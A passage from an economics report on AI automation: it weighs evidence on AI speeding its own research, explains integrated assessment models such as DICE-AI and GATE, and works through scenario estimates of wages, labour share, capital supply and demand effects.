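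A second gap is whether computing power and researchers can substitute for each other. About 90 percent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments make up half the cost of research and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is 0.5, an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double research effort on the same chips. With an elasticity of one, research effort could grow without limit. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in wages and computing prices, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheap alternative, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

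Benefiting from new methods may also require more computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5-fold for small ones. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might therefore keep inventing methods that help only with more computing than it has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists training data, along with computing, as something that could slow progress.

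The third gap is how much research AI already does. One way to estimate this is from spending. Older estimates suggest that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI researcher. If so, running these AI systems would have to account for at least half of all research spending before one more point raised total research effort by 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share. They cite a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used by its coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but without the starting share, we can't tell how large the spending has become.

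### Completed tasks and faster research

AI labs have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. The company also said AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled.

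Both statements can be true, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose AI did a quarter of all research tasks at no cost and the researchers moved to the rest. The previous section's formula for free tasks implies that research would be 1.33 times as fast if tasks can't substitute for each other at all, and 1.8 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. Even if research speed doubled over 16 points of the index, the gain would be only about 4 percent per point, well below either threshold.

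Success on research tasks has risen quickly in some tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems reproduced the results of published papers about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had almost reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Other results are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Anthropic also cautions that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development.

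Doubling an AI agent's success rate does not necessarily double the amount of research that gets done. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten three-hour tasks and it completes four of them, up from two a few months earlier. That saves 12 hours instead of 6. If she spends half an hour explaining and checking each task, including the failures, the net saving is 7 hours instead of 1. How much research this adds depends on whether she can use those hours, since she may have to wait for computing time to run an experiment. The saving is also smaller if the agent did work that she would otherwise have skipped because it wasn't worth three hours.

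The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents. Researchers presumably choose tasks they expect the agents to manage, which makes the rate higher than it would be for research as a whole. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, so the rate could rise more slowly than the agents' abilities.

OpenAI calculated that in mid-August its agents put in 3.1 days of work, or agent-workdays, for each day that a researcher worked. This measures effort, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of "research output". Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned that the number may sound like three additional researchers. Agent-workdays belong in R, the research input in the equation, and only after an adjustment for how much an agent's day is worth.

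Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. In a note for the evaluation group METR, Kwa (2026) calculated from this that researchers more than doubled their output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. If Anthropic is right that research was not yet twice as fast in August, a line of code is probably worth less now that AI writes most code. METR (2026) also cautioned that code production is hard to convert into research productivity.

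Much of research is deciding what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score against the human researcher's choice rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. This is better evidence than code counts that AI is taking over the remaining human tasks, but it doesn't show how much time a better choice saves.

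Pretraining loss is closer to a measure of research output. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Standard scaling laws predict loss from computing power and data. A faster fall in loss than these laws predict would be good evidence that research methods had improved, though not that AI had improved them.

Measures of what models can do also record results rather than research effort. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration in three of four such measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, a new type of system. To estimate the return to research, economists would need to know how much research effort rose over the same months. If effort also rose sharply, as the growth of OpenAI's coding agents suggests it may have, the return could be modest despite the faster progress.

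Faster AI research may also do little for other industries at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI research, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. They think narrow capabilities are likely to accelerate first, in work such as programming and mathematics where a computer can check the answer. Software research could then speed up while drug trials and factory design continue at much the same pace. The explosion simulated by Davidson and colleagues needs only 5 percent automation in the other sectors, but a laboratory can't tell from records of its own research whether even that much automation is happening there.

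## What does a model that includes computing power add?

AI systems that do research run on computers that someone has to pay for. Most of the models described so far count computers as ordinary capital or take the amount of computing power as given. An integrated assessment model instead combines a model of a technical or scientific system with a model of the economy, so that each affects the other. Economists have used such models for climate change since the early 1990s, and some now cover AI.

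### The climate example

The best-known climate model of this kind is DICE, which William Nordhaus developed by attaching a simple description of the climate to a growth model. Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys part of what the economy produces. An imaginary planner divides what is left between consumption, new capital and cutting emissions, in whatever way makes people best off over time. In the 2023 version, the damage is:

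share of output lost = 0.347 percent × (degrees of warming)²

Three degrees of warming therefore reduces output by 3.1 percent, and six degrees by 12.5 percent. Nobody has seen an economy at six degrees of warming, so the square in this formula is a guess. The economist Robert Pindyck complained in 2013 that the precise results of such models make the guesses behind them hard to see. He also argued that modellers can get almost any carbon price they like by changing how much they discount future consumption.

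*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds an AI sector to DICE. In the resulting model, DICE-AI, AI capital uses a lot of energy, speeds up TFP growth and raises the capital share. The paper considers two growth assumptions. If AI resembles earlier information technology, income per person grows about 2.1 percent a year. If it resembles an industrial revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1 degrees of warming by 2100 in the first case and 0.8 degrees in the second. The climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second.

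Limiting warming to two degrees raises the best level of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1 to 12.7 percent of output in the industrial-revolution case, because climate damage would otherwise reduce what AI capital earns. This result would be hard to guess without joining the two systems. But Ye and colleagues choose the growth rates by analogy with history, so their model can't help anyone decide which case is more likely. They find that the choice of growth rates affects the balance between AI and climate investment more than AI's own emissions do.

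### From dollars to automated tasks

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, tried instead to derive AI's effect on growth from engineering quantities. Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model produced the growth rates that Potlogea and Ho report. In it, investment in chips and research raises effective compute, and effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, which pays for more investment.

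The calculation starts with the price of a chip. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip when the model came out, cost $30,000 to $40,000 and could do about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. That is roughly 10^18 operations a year for each dollar. Better software gets more out of the same operations, so:

effective compute = operations per year × software efficiency

growth of effective compute = software progress + new chips as a share of existing chips − depreciation

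Software improves by 70 percent a year at the start of the default run. Each year, 30 percent of the chips wear out or become obsolete. Better software helps every installed chip, whereas a better chip design helps only when someone buys the new chips. Both kinds of progress follow the research equation from the previous section, with spending as the input, and both slow as they approach their ceilings. The ceiling for chips is 100,000 times today's operations per dollar.

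Buying many chips quickly is expensive, because a chip factory takes about two years to build and depends on specialised suppliers. GATE represents this with adjustment costs. If x is the number of chips bought in a year as a share of those already installed, the default settings imply:

average price ÷ list price = ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

Replacing the 30 percent of chips lost each year then costs 2.3 times the list price per chip. Buying as many chips as already exist costs ten times the list price, and buying twice that many costs 39 times the list price.

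The planner also has to divide effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Training is a fixed cost, since a trained system can be copied onto any number of computers, but each use of it takes more computing. To some extent one can replace the other. A smaller system can manage a harder task if it generates many attempts or reasons for longer:

capability = size of largest training run × √(extra computing per task)

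By default, the extra computing can be at most 100,000 times the minimum, which has the same effect as a training run about 316 times larger. Further gains beyond that limit require more training.

The next equation turns capability into automation:

share of tasks AI can do = 10% + 90% × (log capability − log start) / (log full − log start)

Here "full" is the capability at which AI can do every task in the economy, including physical ones, and "start" is where the share begins to rise above its initial 10 percent. The defaults are 10^36.5 operations for "full" and about 10^30.6 for "start". Between these points, every tenfold increase in capability automates another 15 percent of tasks. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Allowing for the extra computing per task, these are the training runs required:

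| Share of tasks AI can do | Training run needed, compared with early 2025 | Date if training grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 10% | 230 times | mid-2027 |
| 30% | 4,800 times | late 2028 |
| 50% | 100,000 times | start of 2030 |
| 100% | 200 million times | 2033 |

The dates come from extrapolating the tenfold annual growth in effective compute mentioned at the start of the report. They are not results of the model, in which growth depends on how much the planner spends.

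Once AI can do a task, GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" available for it by dividing the computing devoted to the task by the computing needed to match one worker's output. The easiest tasks need 10^15 operations a year per worker and the hardest need 10^24, a little more than some estimates for the human brain. The 10^28 operations a year that GATE starts with could replace ten trillion people at something like reading printed characters, but only ten thousand at the hardest work. Within each task, the model adds digital and human workers together. The tasks that still need people then act as weak links, with the elasticity of about 0.6 given earlier.

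### One run of the model

The default run starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion and $200 billion of spending on AI hardware. The planner immediately raises AI investment to $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. This produces the 23 percent growth in 2027 mentioned earlier. In the model, growth that fast goes with automation of about 30 percent of tasks, so the planner's spending probably leads to that level of automation more than a year earlier than in the table.

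Potlogea and Ho explain the huge investment by the value of full automation. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do the work they are paid for. Reaching it even slightly sooner can therefore justify enormous spending today. The planner keeps investing even though adjustment costs waste most of the money. Spending all $25 trillion on chips would buy only about four times as many as spending $200 billion does.

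The main economic difference between GATE and the Solow model, which has a fixed saving rate, is that in GATE beliefs about future automation affect investment now. Potlogea and Ho test this with a planner who faces a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. They also assume that investors capture only part of the benefit of research. Initial AI investment falls from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, and the uncertainty about automation accounts for nearly all of the reduction.

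Because the model includes investment, readers can compare it with actual investment. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That is up from $433 million in 2023, but more than 600 companies would have to spend at the 2026 rate to reach $25 trillion.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, including expected regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and conformism among investors, but they can't say which matters most. They take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. That second interpretation seems at least as strong, because investors who thought the default run was even 10 percent likely would have good reason to spend far more than they do,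 unless they expected competitors or governments to take most of the gains.

### What the 2026 evidence says about the inputs

GATE includes many claims that an engineer could test, while a growth model with a single stock of capital includes few. Some of GATE's claims are about things that researchers now measure every few months.

A model that includes computing power adds the price of AI. In GATE, progress in hardware and software initially makes effective compute two to three times cheaper each year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell much faster, by about 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, for instance, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost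 0.04 cents.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because effective compute is only part of a task's cost in GATE. When a task first becomes possible, AI needs up to 100,000 times the minimum computing power to do it. Each tenfold increase in training then cuts that extra computing power 100-fold, until the task reaches its minimum. After that, only better chips and software lower the cost. If training grows tenfold a year, the cost of a newly possible task falls more than 200-fold a year at first, and only two- to threefold a year later. Roodman and Bye find a less extreme version of the same pattern, in which the cost of reaching a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

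This gives some support to the model's description of training and use, but other explanations fit too. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, an economist replying to the article, asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss. GATE includes neither premiums nor below-cost prices, because its planner pays only for resources.

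Other measurements give very different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a quality-adjusted index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half, which is close to GATE's figure for effective compute. Zhu's result probably differs from Epoch AI's estimate partly because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches a score, while many customers pay for more expensive ones.

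Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens, the small pieces of text that customers pay for. A forecaster who put the 13-fold fall into a model of firms' costs would therefore overstate how much cheaper AI had become for those customers. Zhu's index is also sensitive to which tests it includes. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of models, but it shifts the index by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of its measured fall.

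The evidence on chips suggests that GATE's adjustment costs are too high. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. With GATE's default settings, buying chips that fast would cost at least 15 times the list price. But in November 2026 Epoch AI still described AI chips as costing tens of thousands of dollars each, about as much as an H100 did when GATE came out. Buyers also pay for buildings, power and cooling, but these cost far less than 14 times the price of the chips. The planner should therefore get many more chips for its money. Correcting this would probably speed up automation in a run that is already implausibly fast, so the model's main errors must be elsewhere.

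The same research raises doubts about whether operations are the right measure of computing. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, nearly twice as much as capacity measured in operations. Running an agent also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which effective compute leaves out.

The number of digital workers is harder to check. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents that could soon exist if they all ran on cheap models. This lies between GATE's figures of ten thousand and ten trillion, but that range is so wide that almost any count would fit. An agent is also not the same as a worker. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

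We can't learn much from these measurements about the automation curve, which matters more than the price of chips. The estimate that full automation needs 10^36.5 operations dates from 2020 and is based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Erdil and colleagues consider anything from 10^33 to 10^41 reasonable. Even the 10 percent starting share was chosen partly to make the model match past spending on computers, so we can't compare it directly with the 14 percent affected share that Korinek and colleagues estimate for mid-2026. The curve has the same role as the damage formula in DICE, in that the quantities around it are measurable but the results depend on a relationship that people have observed only at its lower end.

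### Where critics and authors agree

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast *Justified Posteriors*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin make much the same complaint about the curve. They call it S-shaped, although it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale with flat sections at both ends, but their objection doesn't depend on the shape. When Fradkin changed the setting for how early automation begins from 55 to 40 percent, which is within the allowed range, the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a number nobody knows could shift the results by a year.

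Benzell then entered the most pessimistic values the online version accepts, and the model still projected that the world economy would grow 10 percent in 2030. He thinks a useful model should at least allow for AI that doesn't transform growth. The add-ons for uncertainty and slow job changes don't allow for that, because AI still eventually automates everything. A user can have the model's planner take into account the possibility that AI stalls at 60 percent of tasks, but can't run a scenario in which it does.

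They also object to using one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks. Some tasks easily replace each other, while others are useless without each other, and Benzell argues that the few pairs of the second kind hold an economy back. He advises users to choose a lower elasticity than the average pair of tasks would suggest. Potlogea and Ho reply to this kind of criticism in general, without mentioning the podcast. They point out that growth still accelerates with stronger weak links, and they worry that adding one obstacle after another would force the model to give the answer its critics want. That worry is fair when obstacles are added to make a model look sensible, but it is a weaker reason to leave out obstacles that economists have measured independently, such as the years firms take to reorganise.

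The assumption of a single planner draws the most criticism. Real companies race each other and repeat much of the same work, so Benzell suggests dividing the computing used for training by five, the number of leading laboratories. That reduction equals less than a year of growth at a tenfold annual rate. Fradkin thinks it's a larger problem that companies invest too little in a new technology when they can't capture its full benefit. Benzell would replace the planner's choice with a saving rate that the model's users set. A single household representing the whole world can't show how saving could change as income shifts to owners of capital or as governments run deficits.

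Reading the paper didn't change the podcasters' estimate of the chance of 20 percent growth in 2027, which stayed at about one in a thousand, but both still see value in the model. They like its distinction between training and running AI, which Benzell had not seen economists think hard about before. Fradkin sees GATE mainly as a way to help technologists and economists talk to each other, because it sets out technologists' beliefs clearly and lets economists point to the steps they doubt.

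Erdil and colleagues acknowledge many of the same weaknesses. In their model, workers whose tasks disappear either move to other tasks at once or never work again. The model doesn't include new tasks or separate office work from manual work, partly because nobody has good figures for what robots will cost. It also ignores training data, which could run short even if there are enough chips.

Some of the omissions lower GATE's growth forecasts instead. AI in GATE improves only chips and software, so TFP stays constant even after full automation. Erdil and colleagues left out other research partly because including it would make growth infinite for many settings, leaving the planner's problem with no usable solution. Some AI researchers also consider GATE's treatment of software too cautious. The model's default settings imply a return to research spending of about 0.44, which is too low for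 software progress to keep accelerating by itself.

A technical limit on training runs could take effect just as automation begins. Training spreads calculations over many chips, but some steps have to wait for others, and moving data between chips takes time. Erdil and colleagues cite work suggesting that these delays could severely restrict training runs somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. In the model's default settings, the automated share of tasks starts to rise above 10 percent at about 10^28 and reaches half before 10^31. Better software would postpone the problem, because the model counts effective operations and the limit applies to actual ones. AI engineers could probably say more about this limit than about the automation curve, and using their estimates could delay most of the simulated growth by years.

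Erdil and colleagues most want economists to replace the planner with companies, workers and investors who trade with one another. The model would then produce interest rates, which forecasters could compare with those in financial markets long before AI automated much work. It would also produce wages, which the present version lacks.

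## Who would receive the income?

The 2026 scenario model by Korinek and colleagues includes wages, which GATE does not, so it can show how workers and owners of capital would divide the gains from AI. It tracks how pay for each task changes once AI can do it.

### The wages of an automated task

In the "substantial" scenario, AI can help with 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it for those tasks 40 percent of the time, so it takes part in 12 percent of all work, weighted by pay. Three quarters of this use is automation. Capital therefore takes over 9 percent of the work people used to do and receives all the wages once paid for it. As in the law-firm example, the amount that shifts to capital at this step is the same whether the machine saves the firm $1 or $36.

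New tasks would restore some of this pay to workers. The scenario includes one new task for every four that AI takes over, which reduces the loss to 6.75 percent of the wage bill. In the United States, new tasks offset more of the automation in the past. They roughly kept pace with it between 1947 and 1987, and replaced about half of the automated tasks between 1987 and 2017.

Prices also affect the split. The work that people still do becomes expensive compared with automated work, and because tasks need each other, spending shifts towards it, as it did towards the house painter. This raises the labour share by about 2 percent. Capital also becomes more expensive, which lowers the labour share by about 1.5 percent. In total:

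change in labour share ≈ −6.75 + 2.0 − 1.5 ≈ −6 percent

The labour share falls from 60 to about 56 percent of income.

### When capital is scarce

Wages can still rise when the labour share falls, because total income is larger. In a competitive economy, workers and owners of capital receive all of the income between them, so a gain in TFP must raise what one or both of them earn:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital ≈ TFP gain

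The rental price is the cost of using a dollar's worth of capital for a year. In the model, it is 11.5 cents without AI, of which 5 cents replace what wears out and 6.5 cents go to the owner.

Suppose first that investors will supply any amount of capital at that price. The rental price then stays the same, and workers get the whole TFP gain of 0.032 (in logarithms). Dividing by 0.6 gives a rise in the average wage of about 5.5 percent. Automation doesn't hold wages down in this case, because displaced workers find plenty of equipment to work with elsewhere at the same rental price.

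In practice, automated tasks need machines that someone has to build. Firms in the substantial scenario would want about 17.2 percent more capital at the old rental price. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of capital supply at 3, so each 1 percent rise in the rental price increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. It also reduces firms' demand for capital by about 0.8 percent. The price therefore has to rise by 17.2 / 3.8, or about 4.5 percent. The higher rental price absorbs 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018 of the TFP gain, which leaves 0.014 for workers. The average wage rises 2.4 percent by this approximation and 1.9 percent in the exact solution.

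The full simulations add unemployment and a small gain from faster research, so their results differ slightly. They show how much depends on the elasticity (percent above the path without AI, 2030):

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: GDP | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Substantial: average wage | −1.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Extreme: GDP | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
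| Extreme: average wage | −9.2 | 9.7 | 18.3 | 30.1 |

GDP rises in every column, but AI lowers the average wage if the elasticity is 1. By the approximate formula, AI raises the average wage in the substantial scenario only if the elasticity is above about 1.3. That threshold would be higher if AI saved less on each task, since automation would then move just as much pay to capital but create less new income. Korinek and colleagues give an example of such "so-so" automation. AI spreads as widely as in the substantial scenario, but 90 percent of its use is automation, no new tasks appear, displaced workers find it harder to change occupation, and the elasticity is 1. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and compensating the workers in the affected occupations would take 84 percent of that gain.

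The value of 3 is half of a long-run estimate by the economists Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, whose model economy takes decades to adjust. One way to judge it is by how much building it implies. Without AI, American capital in 2030 would be worth about 3.5 times GDP, or $117 trillion. The substantial scenario needs 14 percent more capital, or about $16 trillion. Building that in three and a half years would take 14 percent of GDP each year on top of normal investment. The extreme scenario needs 56 percent more capital, or about $66 trillion, which would take more than half of GDP each year.

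Such a boom is hard to believe, but the model probably exaggerates the cost because it has only one kind of capital. Computers wear out faster than buildings, so each dollar invested in them has to earn more per year. If all the new capital lost 30 percent of its value a year, as chips do in GATE, a stock about a third as large would earn the same income. AI engineers know more than economists about what equipment automated office work would need and how long it would last. Their estimates could determine whether wages rise or fall in these scenarios.

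### Where displaced workers go

In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. Other occupations include electricians, drivers and cooks. As cognitive work gets cheaper, the economy grows and demand for work in these other occupations grows too. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the online version of the model, gives the example of construction, where faster designs and permits could lead to more building projects.

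In the substantial scenario, the other occupations eventually need 7 to 8 percent more workers, who can only come from cognitive jobs. The cognitive group is larger, so losing those workers shrinks it by nearly 5 percent. If people could change jobs instantly, everyone would earn the same wage and nobody would be unemployed for long.

Two delays prevent this. First, cognitive pay closes only half of the gap to its market level each year, and in the meantime firms lay off people they would have kept at lower pay. Second, an unemployed cognitive worker's search for work in the other group is normally only 17 percent as effective as a search in her own, and the substantial and extreme scenarios lower this to 8 and 4 percent. Some workers find the move much harder than others. Among unemployed people who found work, 28 percent of those from sales and office jobs left the cognitive group, compared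 with 10 percent of managers and professionals.

In the substantial scenario, about 2.5 percent of all workers have been displaced from cognitive work by 2030. This includes 1.8 percent of all workers who have moved to other work and 0.7 percent who still need to.

How fast pay adjusts determines whether cognitive workers face mainly lower wages or unemployment. In the extreme scenario with fully flexible pay, the cognitive wage in 2030 is 42 percent below its path without AI, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. If pay closes a tenth of the gap each year, the wage is 2.8 percent above that path, but 24 percent are unemployed.

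### The results for 2030

With the standard settings, the three scenarios give these results (in percent; GDP, TFP, capital, wages and incomes are relative to the path without AI):

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| GDP growth in the last year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| TFP | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Capital stock | 0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
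| Labour share | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Wage, cognitive occupations | 0 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wage, other occupations | 0 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Total labour income | 0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Total capital income | 0 | 3.1 | 18.9 | 81.4 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Output rises more than twice as much as TFP because automation brings in capital, which TFP excludes. The TFP equation from the start of the report, rearranged, shows this for the substantial scenario (in log points):

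3.1 from TFP + 0.42 × 12.9 from capital − 0.5 from unemployment ≈ 8.0

Output rises by 8.3 percent, and about two thirds of that comes from added capital. A forecaster who quotes only TFP would miss most of the increase. GDP includes all of it but doesn't subtract the cost of the new machines.

In the extreme scenario, workers together earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Their share of income falls from about 60 percent to 45 percent, but the economy is 1.32 times as large, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. The average wage is nearly 10 percent higher, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs. Cognitive workers as a group lose 31 percent of their income, and workers in other occupations gain about the same amount in dollars.

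Korinek and colleagues point out that the rise in GDP is almost three times what cognitive workers lose. By their estimate, making up the loss would take about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. But GDP includes the cost of replacing worn-out machines. With 56 percent more capital, replacement takes up about 10 of the 32 percentage points by which GDP rises, so the extra income left to share is only about twice the loss. If the new capital were all computers that lost 30 percent of their value a year, the extreme scenario would be easier to finance, but replacement would take up about 20 points and the remaining gain would barely exceed the loss.

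### Measured and assumed inputs

Almost everything that distinguishes the three scenarios is an assumption:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes, normal unemployment and job search | See above | Measured in American survey data |
| Affected share, mid-2026 | 14% | Measured from use of Claude |
| Diffusion share, mid-2026 | 10% | Judgement based on surveys of firms |
| Affected share, diffusion share and gain per task, 2030 | Differ by scenario | Assumed |
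| Automation as a share of AI use | 50, 75 or 90% | Assumed; the lowest resembles chat use today |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5, 0.25 or 0 | The first resembles 1987–2017; the others are assumed |
| Missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10, 25 or 50% | Assumed |
| Wage gap closed each year | 50% | Assumed; economists have no agreed value |
| Elasticity of capital supply | 3 | Assumed |

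The starting labour share of 60 percent is a conventional figure, but others are lower. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that the share reached a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Statisticians define the share in several ways, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but the choice between them affects the forecast. If capital already receives 47 percent of income, each rise in the price of capital costs workers more, and the wage gain in the substantial scenario is about a fifth smaller by the approximate formulas.

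### Jobs that combine easy and hard tasks

All cognitive workers in the model earn the same wage, and anyone who switches to the other group immediately earns that group's wage. In reality, displaced workers usually take a pay cut of 10 to 20 percent when they find new work, and those who change occupation tend to lose the most. The model therefore understates the harm to people who have to switch groups.

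It also can't show pay rising in one exposed job and falling in another. Several recent models treat a job as a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of skill. If AI takes over a lawyer's proofreading and filing, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people can do it and pay tends to rise. If AI instead takes over the legal judgement and leaves the filing, more people can do the job and pay falls. This is the main result of Autor and Thompson's 2025 model, as Korinek and colleagues summarise it. They also cite a model by Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson in which technology that standardises tasks lowers wages without reducing employment, so the loss would not appear in the unemployment rate.

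Anthropic reports that some outside economists who reviewed the model doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. If clients wanted many more contract reviews once they became cheap, law firms might hire more lawyers to check them. Setting the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 rules this out for cognitive work as a whole. To test that assumption, economists need to know which of a job's tasks AI can do, not just how many, because AI doing the same share of a lawyer's tasks can raise or lower the lawyer's pay, depending on which tasks they are.

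### Who owns the new capital

Capital income rises by 81 percent in the extreme scenario, but the model has no households that own the capital. It represents the supply of capital only as a curve relating the amount supplied to its price, and some of that capital may come from abroad.

The 81 percent also overstates what today's owners would gain. The rental price of capital rises by only 16 percent, and most of the increase in capital income goes to whoever finances new capital. For someone who already owns shares and saves nothing more, the yearly return after depreciation rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, or by 28 percent. A household whose wages fell by 31 percent, the average for cognitive workers, would break even only if capital had provided just over half of its income beforehand, which is true of few people of working age.

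*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that know the wages of automated jobs will go to whoever controls the AI systems, which gives them a reason to save more before that happens. But people who expect to be much richer may save less, because they see no need to go without now. Korinek and colleagues leave out the link between growth and the return savers demand, and note that including it could raise the return on capital substantially. Wages would then rise less.

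### Capital from other countries

In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye (2024) model households that save and divide more than 150 countries into 17 regions. Firms in each region decide whether to adopt a new technology that uses more capital and less labour. In the main scenario, automation lowers the American labour share ten times as fast as recent trends would, and capital's share reaches 60 percent by 2060.

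American firms adopt the technology at once because wages are high and capital is cheap. By 2050, American GDP is more than 70 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, but world GDP is almost unchanged. Investment flows to the countries that automate, while people who expect to be rich spend their savings. Interest rates rise everywhere, and countries with cheap labour can't afford the machines. China doesn't adopt the newest technology until 2046.

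Korinek and colleagues assume a high elasticity of capital supply, partly because investors around the world can pay for computing equipment. Benzell and Ye's results suggest that this argument holds for one country but less well for the world, because American firms get their capital at the expense of growth elsewhere. Capital flows that improve the forecast for American wages could therefore worsen forecasts for India or Africa. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) use a newer version of the model in *The Global Transition* and project that with transformative AI the United States would produce 25 percent of world output in 2100 and China 17 percent.

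The 2024 simulation divides US earners into the top 4 percent, the next 20 percent and the remaining 76 percent. In the main scenario all three groups are better off, but average yearly pay between 2022 and 2060 rises by $350,000 in the top group and only $10,000 in the bottom one. If the technology also favours highly skilled workers, the bottom group's pay falls from 22 to 4 percent of GDP, and every member born before 2060 is worse off than without the technology. Most of this difference would not show up in the average labour share.

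International capital also limits what governments can do. Benzell and Ye simulate paying every American $5,000 a year. If a progressive income tax or a consumption tax funds the payments, the bottom group gains considerably, but GDP in 2050 is 2 to 3 percent lower. If the United States alone raises its corporate tax to fund them, businesses leave and all three groups lose. Benzell and Ye also simulate helping young workers save so that more people own capital. This benefits low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 but lowers GDP by 5 percent by 2100.

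### Can lost wages shrink demand?

None of this matters if nobody buys the output. Korinek and colleagues assume that someone does, so job losses in their model can't cause a slump in spending that leads to more job losses. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out when that could happen. In his simplest model, firms produce only what people want to buy:

output = basic spending / (1 − the part of each extra dollar of income that people spend)

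Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 cents. With a labour share of 60 percent, average spending is 62 cents per extra dollar. If basic spending, which doesn't depend on income, is 38, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62), or 100. Suppose AI then lowers the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. The lower prices raise basic spending only to 40, because owners already have most of what they want. Average spending per extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents, and output falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52, although the machines could produce far more.

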